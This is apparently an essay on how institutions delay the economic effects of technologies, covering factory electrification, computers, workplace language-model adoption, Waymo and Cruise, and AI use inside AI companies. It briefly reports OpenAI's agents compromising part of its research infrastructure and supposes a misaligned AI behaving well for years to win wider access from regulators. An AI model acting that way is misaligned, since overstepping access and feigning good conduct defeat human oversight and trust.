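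For the whole economy, the model gives the amount by which official statistics understate productivity growth in a given year:

understatement = h × s × (g_I − g_K)

Here h is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of visible investment in the technology, and s is the visible investment's share of output. g_I and g_K are the growth rates of that visible investment and of the capital stock. With h at 2 and s at 2%, the statistics understate growth by 0.4 percentage points when investment grows by 20% and capital by 10%. If investment growth later drops to 5%, they overstate growth by 0.2 points. The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate.

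Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated, in the version of their paper published in 2021, that US productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017 if the hidden assets that go with computers and software are counted. In a revised working paper, they put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. If both figures are right, official statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. However, their method treats a company's stock-market value above that of its visible assets as a sign of hidden investment, so a stock-market bubble could look like productive capital.

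Recent evidence from American factories suggests that the early losses are partly real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before language models were widely used. The AI included machine vision for quality control and sales forecasting software. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI by 2021.

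Plants with more AI than average were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation on a combined index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, produced an estimated loss of about 44%, but this estimate covers only plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on having the right skills. McElheran and colleagues warn against applying it to the typical user. Plants that used more AI also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which are signs of disruption.

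The gains came later, and mostly at younger plants, where a similar increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. These results cover only businesses that survived, so they probably overstate AI's benefits somewhat. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well.

Banks may be going through something similar. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) estimates that adopting generative AI cut US banks' return on equity by about 4.3 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because the study counts a bank as an adopter if it mentions generative AI in its regulatory filings, and return on equity measures profit rather than productivity.

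### Shorter lags between countries

The American cases might be unusual, so a broader comparison helps. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over the past two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely, but newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones, so a forecast for AI that used the 45-year average would probably overestimate the delay.

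These lags measure how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how many people then use it. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get a technology, but falling further behind in how intensively they use it. Intensive use matters more for economic growth, but the date of arrival may matter more for a harm that needs only one user.

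Electricity also spread faster in countries that started later. Britain didn't start building most of its national grid until 1929, yet David and Wright report that by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. By 1930, Japanese factories had switched to electricity more completely than American ones, although Japan depended entirely on borrowed technology. Both countries could copy methods that American firms had worked out by trial and error. AI companies and their customers can also copy one another, and much of what they copy is software.

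### How far the precedent applies to AI

In both American cases, large gains followed a long delay, so they are better evidence that institutions delay a technology's effects than that institutions cap them. The surges ended, and growth in factory productivity dropped to just under 2% a year between 1929 and 1937. Rearranging a factory brings a large gain only once, which limits how much a given technology can add but does not show that slow institutions permanently blocked its benefits.

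The computer case gives some support to the claim about superhuman AI. Jones's point about transistors applies even to the best years, when growth in output per hour rose by only about one percentage point. A more powerful motor would also have done little for a factory that still relied on line shafts, as the weak-link model would predict.

AI, however, might be able to plan its own installation, which motors and office computers could not do. Early users of electricity needed a lot of expert help. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and had engineers plan and install them for free, because the gains from unit drive depended on using it intelligently. If AI can do the specialists' work, as Alexander expects, it could offer the same service to every firm at once. Near-human AI might be able to do much of this too. Adoption would then speed up at both levels of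 ability, and the gap between them would depend on the problems that good human engineers cannot solve.

A sceptic can reply that reorganisation depends on people and politics, whatever the technology can do. The history of factories strongly supports this. Engineers were recommending separate motors for groups of machines by 1891, and some already wanted a motor on every tool by 1895. Productivity did not surge until more than twenty years later, so a shortage of good ideas was not the main obstacle. David and Wright argue that such changes require people to rethink their jobs and products, and may require political adjustments because some groups lose out. They consider delay a normal part of this. Even a brilliant plan for a new factory would leave the owner's existing loans and any local political opposition in place.

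But new firms can start with a new technology without waiting for established ones to adopt it. By 1929 the cotton mills of North Carolina, many of them recent, bought 77% of their power from utilities, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older. A company designed around AI from the start would have no old departments to reorganise, though it would still need customers, permits and electricity. The reply is therefore more convincing about how long existing institutions will take to change than about how long they can hold everyone else back.

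We cannot tell from this history whether AI will follow the same course. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest largely on different views of how technology develops, including how far ahead anyone can predict. Anyone who chooses the electric motor as the precedent is assuming that AI is a tool people must fit into their work.

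These cases are also about benefits, and the obstacles held back owners who wanted a profitable factory. Computers caused harm sooner. In November 1988, a year after Solow's remark and several years before productivity growth picked up, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between computers over the internet. It disabled an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected at the time. Morris said he had not meant to do damage, but the program made far more copies of itself than he expected. It spread without any firm having to reorganise its work or even decide to use it.

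## Language models in workplaces since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and language models have since reached offices much faster than electric motors reached factories. An office worker needs only a browser to try one, whereas a factory owner had to pay for motors and wiring. Yet most studies so far find little effect on pay, employment or output. Those small effects support the claim about superhuman AI only if slow institutions explain them and better models would have made little difference.

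### Access, use and reliance

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 firms every two weeks on whether they have recently used AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did, as Tabarrok reports in *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function. The share of firms reporting such use rose from 17.3% to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

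The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, as Willison explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The share was 25.0% at the start of November. Large firms are more likely to use AI, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) estimates that the 18% of firms using it last winter employed 32% of workers.

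Other counts are much higher because they measure different things. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI above half in September 2026. But as Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), such figures come from the payments company Ramp's data on transactions by a sample of businesses. The consultancy McKinsey reports that nearly nine in ten organisations use AI regularly, but more than a third of the people it surveyed work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

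None of these figures measures how much anyone relies on AI. A firm counts as a user whether one employee asked a chatbot to shorten an email or AI handles every invoice. Hours of use are more informative. The AI Futures Project quotes an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. That share has probably risen since, though perhaps not by much among senior managers. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

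Executives also reported that AI had little effect on their firms. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives saw no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% saw none on sales per employee. The Census Bureau got similar answers when it asked firms last winter about the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% reported no change in employment because of AI, and the rest were almost evenly divided between increases and decreases.

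### Danish records of pay and hours

The most detailed evidence about workers comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest round in late 2024. The researchers worked with the national statistics office to link the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

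They compared how users' pay changed after ChatGPT's release with how similar non-users' pay changed. This cancels out any lasting pay difference between the groups, such as one caused by users being more skilled. They estimated an effect on pay and hours close to zero and ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), ruled out effects above 1% and put the average time saved at 3%.

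Even people who used chatbots daily, or who reported large benefits, earned no more than they otherwise would have. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or dismiss people differently from other workplaces. Jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI declined in Denmark, as they did in the United States, but firms that adopted chatbots did not account for the decline.

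This evidence is strong on pay and hours but much weaker on output. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test whether firms that used chatbots produced more. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, which could raise output without changing anyone's hours. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect on both groups, such as lower pay across a whole occupation. The records end in December 2024, before most workplaces had access to AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves.

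### Experienced programmers

Programmers took up agents early, so they offer a better test of stronger models. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

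A second trial, which started in August 2025, suggested instead that AI saved developers time. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. It thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks in case METR made them do those without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away some participants. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made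 it hard to tell how long a task took.

Programmers' own estimates are much higher. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how far developers had misjudged the effect in the first trial.

Savings on individual tasks can be larger still. METR (2026) examined records of seven staff members using the coding agent Claude Code and estimated that they finished the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times as fast, which it treats as an upper limit. By the weak-link arithmetic, a programmer who does a third of the job ten times as fast finishes the whole job only 1.43 times as fast. People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so the time saved on those tasks overstates the value added.

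Still, in less than a year, the ten returning developers went from losing time with AI to probably saving time. Their employers, projects and skills changed little, so the most likely explanation is better tools, along with practice in using them. Greater AI capability seems to have raised output quickly in this occupation.

### Better models and faster adoption

The Census survey is a rough test of whether use across the wider economy rises as models improve. The Bureau questions six groups of firms in turn, so each firm answers once every twelve weeks. Each average below covers one full rotation and is calculated from Kent Applied's record.

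| Twelve weeks ending | Average share of firms using AI | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | 17.9% | |
| April 19, 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 |
| July 12, 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 |
| October 4, 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 |

Adoption sped up during a year in which AI companies released several stronger models. That fits the idea that better models weaken the obstacles to adoption. But new technologies often spread faster once early users have shown others how to use them, so adoption could have sped up even if the models had not improved.

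Companies with more resources have adopted AI agents more widely. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Both groups could buy the same agents, so the difference probably comes from large firms having more money, more staff and more work to give the agents. Better models did not make up for these disadvantages at smaller firms within the year.

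Even a large gain in ability may go unused. Few ChatGPT users chose OpenAI's stronger "thinking" models before August 2025, when the company released GPT-5, which could select them automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor report in AI as Normal Technology that use of the thinking models then rose dramatically, which they take as a sign that progress depends on turning models into usable products.

They are right that the extra capability had little effect while people had to choose it from a menu. But some obstacles can disappear easily, as this one did. Each factory owner had to pay for a new layout, whereas a single company changed which model hundreds of millions of people used, and none of them had to learn anything. Users' habits can therefore delay the use of a new capability for a year and still offer little protection after that.

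### Productivity in the national statistics

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve model, estimated in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He argued that firms were beginning to benefit from their earlier investment in AI.

The surveys suggest that AI did not cause most of that increase. US executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.25% over the next three years, or about 0.75% a year. Even if that yearly gain had arrived early, it would explain only a little over half of the extra 1.3 percentage points, and hardly any executives said it had arrived. Humlum and Vestergaard cite an even lower forecast, by Daron Acemoglu, that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

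Productivity also rises for reasons unrelated to AI, for instance when firms cut their least productive jobs or buy more equipment, and statisticians revise the figures for years afterwards. On the other hand, executives may not notice gains that employees make informally, and sales per employee is a crude measure for a firm that uses AI to improve quality. One year of strong productivity growth is not enough to decide between these explanations.

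### A lasting limit or an early dip

Small effects so far could mean that organisations permanently limit what AI can add, or that most firms are still at the bottom of the J-curve, spending time and money on changes that will bring gains later.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that organisations can reduce or cancel the gains from AI. They list five reasons, including layers of management between the people who set AI policy and those who do the work, goals that AI does little to advance, and weak incentives to use it properly. In their model, a score between zero and one for how well the organisation is set up reduces the effective number of experts who can apply AI. A firm with a score of 0.2 gets a fifth of AI's potential contribution.

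This makes AI less useful at every level of ability, but further improvement still has value. If the AI in that firm became ten times as productive, its contribution would also grow tenfold, from a low base. Extra capability would add nothing only if the score were zero, or if it fell as AI improved, perhaps because managers demanded more checks. The paper offers a model and examples, but no measurements of how the score changes.

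In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints hold back the rest. Greater capability might not remove this limit. In fields such as law, competition can also use up the gains, and better AI would make this worse. If the lawyers on both sides of a dispute can draft documents twice as fast, each side may file twice as many, and the dispute takes as long as before.

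The evidence for a J-curve comes mainly from the new work that AI creates. Humlum and Vestergaard found that about 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17% where employers did. Around 26% of the new AI-related tasks involved fitting chatbots into the workplace, such as writing rules for their use, which is the kind of investment that precedes gains in the J-curve model. Kikuchi's study of US banks is also consistent with a J-curve. Return on equity fell by 5.2 percentage points at smaller banks that adopted AI but by only 1.3 at larger ones, which can spread the costs of adoption over more business.

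However, another 35% of the new tasks in Denmark involved checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules. Teachers, for example, reported having to detect homework written with AI. This kind of work may never go away, in which case checking could remain a weak link.

Better data could separate the two explanations:

- **Productivity by years since adoption.** On a J-curve, firms that adopted AI in 2023 should pull ahead of similar firms by 2027 or so. Under a lasting limit, they would stay about level.
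- **The kind of work AI creates.** Setting up AI should take less time as firms finish reorganising. If checking keeps growing in step with output, the limit is more likely to last.
- **New firms.** If companies founded around AI gain no more than established ones, the J-curve is a poor explanation.
- **The effect of a new model on firms that have already reorganised.** If their output rises soon after each release, capability was holding them back. If it does not, something else was.

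The last comparison is the most relevant to superhuman AI. A J-curve would mean only that the benefits come late, but the claim holds only if the benefits of further capability stay small after firms have adapted. The Danish researchers already have the records of workers and workplaces, and with company accounts for later years they could make some of these comparisons.

Until then, executives' forecasts are a rough guide. Executives in all four countries expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over three years. Firms have become good at predicting whether they will use AI. According to TechInformed's summary of a US government paper, over 20% expected in late 2025 to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. But in the same paper, early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what happened later in their industries,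 so their forecasts of its effects deserve less trust.

### Use without permission

Many workers have used AI chatbots without their employers' support. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 41% of people whose employers offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot had still used a chatbot at work. US figures suggest a similar pattern. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that about 41% of respondents to a national survey of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Yet firms that said they used AI employed only 32% of workers, so even if all of those workers used it, some people elsewhere must have used it too. Part of the gap may come from differences between the surveys, including the business survey's exclusion of government employees.

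Professionals in sensitive jobs also use language models. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Some lawyers have cited nonexistent court cases that their chatbots generated. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

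"AI as Normal Technology" describes more modest use of AI in medicine. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but often for routine work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys evidently counted different people or different kinds of use. Doctors remain liable for their mistakes whichever tool they use, so they have a reason to check a chatbot's suggestions.

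Unapproved use also tends to be light. Among Danish workers without support from their employers, 7% used chatbots daily. Among those with encouragement, training and a company chatbot, 28% did, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Employers therefore influence how much people rely on AI much more than whether they try it. Reliance matters more for productivity, because an occasional question to a chatbot changes little in a day's work.

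Harm can follow from much less use. In April 2025 the US government announced tariffs based on a formula that made little economic sense, and reporters noticed that four popular chatbots recommended the same method. The government denied having used AI. Whether or not it did, the AI Futures Project is right that an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session, which would barely register in a survey of work hours. Slow institutional approval of a tool therefore does not reliably keep staff from acting on its advice.

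More capable AI would probably make such use harder to prevent. Many Danish employers restricted ChatGPT in 2023, but by late 2024 only about 6% prohibited chatbots and 43% encouraged them. METR paid its developers for their time, and they could have done their tasks without AI, yet many preferred to leave those tasks out of the trial. An employer that tried to take the tools away would presumably face stronger resistance, because its staff would still have deadlines.

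## Driverless cars below and above human safety

A company needs a permit to run driverless cars on California's roads, whereas an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone. In 2023, two companies ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under the same state regulators. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its permits that October and never carried passengers without a driver again. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, now provides more than half a million rides a week. The companies' outcomes differed greatly, but it is harder to say how much their cars differed in ability.

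### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise's cars relied on remote staff to help them through difficult situations. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, and Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars had remote help 2% to 4% of the time. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles for Waymo's cars in California in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles. The figures are three years apart and probably count help differently, but Cruise's rate was 40 to 80 times higher, which suggests that its cars were much less able to drive by themselves. Frequent help is also expensive, because a company that must hire staff as fast as it adds cars saves little by removing the driver.

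On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next morning. The DMV said that the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency.

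On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. KQED reported that it did so because of safety concerns and because Cruise had not disclosed all the details of the crash. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department can act immediately when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", and a suspension has no set length. Within days Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere, as Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

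Nobody has established whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, counted 50 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which a Cruise car was driving itself and there was enough damage that a person would probably have called the police. But companies do not have to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives no crash rate for Cruise. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers. The DMV had no reliable crash rate to go by when it judged the cars unsafe after one terrible crash.

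### Waymo's safety record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes these comparisons with human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

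Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with the federal road-safety agency. For human drivers, it uses police reports from the same counties and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to include them. Without that adjustment, Waymo would calculate that its cars have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82% fewer.

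The comparison has other limits. It covers city streets but not freeways. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. None of the cities gets much snow, and the mileage data can't be adjusted for time of day. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Two more such Waymo crashes would reduce the difference from 95% to 91%.

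Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. IIHS reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and scrapes too minor for most people to report, and found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. A sceptical team at Hunter College in New York concluded in July 2026 that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other for-hire vehicles, but it withdrew the study after Waymo pointed out errors. The corrected version found 62% fewer injury crashes (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*).

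Meanwhile the service grew quickly:

| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 |

The first two figures come from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested that Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if it kept growing at the same rate. Waymo had reached less than half that number when it was operating in six metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). By the end of October it was in 15 cities.

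Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers hardly changed during this growth. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found that, through October 2023, Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the 2.80 for human drivers. The reduction is now 82%, measured by a slightly different method. Weekly rides have risen about fiftyfold since May 2023. Keeping the same advantage in new cities may well have required better software. But Waymo's cars were already much safer than the average driver when Cruise lost its permits, and most of their use came later.

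### Why a small difference in reliability matters so much

A regulator usually has to decide whether a car may operate at all, so a small improvement that brings a car up to the required standard can take it from no use to a lot of use. Insurance can have a similar effect, because California lets companies test driverless cars only if they have $5 million of cover or an equivalent guarantee. The public may want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026) that the cars have "gotta be magnitudes safer".

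Suppose a city tolerates an average of one serious failure a year. Each car drives 50,000 miles a year, which is roughly in line with Waymo's California fleet, and a company needs at least 500 cars to pay for its depots, maps and staff. The largest fleet the city will tolerate is then

largest fleet = 1 / (failures per million miles × 0.05)

Suppose also that the city has depot space for only 1,500 cars.

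| Serious failures per million miles | Largest fleet the city tolerates | Cars in service |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.0025 | 8,000 | 1,500 |

Halving the failure rate from 0.05 to 0.025 takes the company from no service to 800 cars. Cutting the new rate by 90% doesn't quite double the fleet, because the company runs out of depot space. In this example, the value of extra reliability depends on how close the system is to the threshold.

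A company also needs a large fleet to prove that its cars are safe. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a company's cars would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that they crash less often. A fleet of 500 cars covers that distance in seven months, but 50 cars take nearly six years. If regulators keep a fleet small until its safety record is convincing, the company needs more time to build that record.

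When regulators react to single events, luck affects which systems keep their permits. With 500 cars, the system with 0.05 failures per million miles has a 71% chance of at least one serious failure in its first year, and the system with half that rate has a 46% chance. The safer system could therefore be the only one to lose its permit that year.

### What held back the safer cars

Waymo's good record on city streets did not guarantee it access to freeways. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, suspended freeway trips nationwide in May 2026 after problems around construction zones, and gradually brought them back from late July. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" because several had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that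 were slowing traffic. Waymo again suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to such hazards, so better software would make the ban easier to lift.

The first freeway suspension may have reduced use. Hubbard calculates that Waymo's weekly rides in California were about 9% lower in July and August than in June. They reached a record of about 357,000 in September, only 8% above April's peak. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles in the state that quarter without a passenger, possibly because the fleet had grown faster than demand or because the company was preparing new areas.

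The supply of vehicles depends much less on how well the software drives. Production of the Jaguar model Waymo had used ended in December 2024, and Waymo turned to cars made by the Chinese company Zeekr. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, reports that the US charges a 127.5% tariff on Chinese cars and bans imports of those with connected or autonomous software. Even so, a Zeekr fitted with Waymo's sensors costs an estimated $98,000 to $115,000, compared with about $200,000 for the Jaguar. Waymo had 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027.

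Waymo also has to prepare for each new city. Before its planned launch in Germany, it will map the streets and test its cars with specialist drivers (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). It also needs depots where staff can charge, clean and repair the cars. The company can do much of this in several places at once. It opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on the same day in September (Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

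Political opposition is harder for better technology to overcome. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's exclusion from New York to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. After objections from labour leaders, including a union that represents more than 70,000 drivers, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) calls the union the first of its kind in the country. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that Waymo is mapping Chicago's streets while state legislators consider a pilot programme and drivers warn of job losses.

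Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. But a lower crash rate doesn't help a driver who expects to lose work, and a better self-driving car may worry that driver more. This resistance supports the view that extra capability cannot remove every institutional obstacle. However, the obstacles are local, so Waymo could expand in Phoenix and Miami while New York kept it out.

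### Other explanations for the difference

Cruise might have kept some of its permits if it had dealt with regulators better. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise's staff had not intended to mislead officials. It blamed technical difficulties, poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM also blamed poor leadership. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. He adds that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions, so it does little to explain GM's later decision to withdraw.

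The DMV's treatment of Waymo suggests that Cruise's conduct mattered. The DMV took Waymo's cars off freeways but let them continue on city streets, whereas Cruise lost its driverless permits. The comparison is imperfect because the incidents were different, and nobody was dragged under a Waymo. But regulators were probably judging whether they could believe Cruise as well as how its cars drove.

Waymo also had more patient owners. It began as a Google project in 2009, and the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. GM gave up on Cruise long before it could have reached Waymo's size. The effects of money and reliability are hard to separate, though, because investors presumably preferred a company that had kept its permits, and their money then paid for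 more testing.

Two companies are too few to show how much of the gap came from driving ability and how much from candour, money or luck. The evidence for the threshold is better, since one decision by the DMV ended Cruise's driverless service in California, while Waymo could still expand.

### Approval without a test of aims

These institutions widened the practical gap between the two systems, then limited how fast the better one could spread. Whether slow institutions make superhuman AI little different from near-human AI therefore depends on how capable AI must be before they allow its use. If both kinds of AI are well above that level, superhuman AI may be used little more than near-human AI for years. But if a medical regulator let AI prescribe drugs alone only at an error rate that near-human AI could not reach, only superhuman AI would be allowed to do that work.

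More use also creates more opportunities for harm, so a system with a tenth of the failure rate that drives a thousand times as many miles has a hundred times as many failures. This can still be a large improvement for ordinary crashes, because people would have crashed more often over the same distance. That comparison is less reassuring when one fault affects many cars at once. San Francisco has complained to federal officials about traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during power outages (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

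The DMV could stop Cruise because taxis are easy to see and the company obeyed the order. The same power would help against a misaligned AI that needed a visible fleet and an obedient operator. But the DMV acts on crashes and traffic violations, which are poor evidence of what a system is trying to achieve. An AI with aims its developers did not intend could drive perfectly for years if that served those aims, and the DMV would give it access to more roads because of its record.

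## AI research inside AI companies

An AI company can usually use its newest model for its own research without asking anyone, even before customers have seen it, whereas Waymo needs a state's permission before its cars can carry passengers without a driver. This makes AI companies the most important case for timing. If models speed up the research that produces their successors, a few companies could get from near-human to superhuman AI while hospitals and law firms are still learning to use near-human AI.

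### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project ranks AI companies first among the adopters that matter, partly because they face little regulation and their staff are expert users. Adoption inside OpenAI has been fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user in its research department produced 56 times as much text and code with its Codex tool in June 2026 as in November 2025. Its lawyers' use rose to 13 times the November level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June its agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By comparison, executives at ordinary firms were using AI for about an hour and a half a week last winter.

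By October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at customer prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000. In a company survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.

OpenAI has also shown that a company can slow itself down. In July, after its agents had compromised part of its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra models to more secure systems, and the computing power used for their reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. But other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. This partial restriction changed which models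 OpenAI trained more than how much training it did, and the company's own managers decided when to impose it.

### What agents contribute to the research

OpenAI measured how often its agents finished a task without help in its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI gives these estimates:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
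|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

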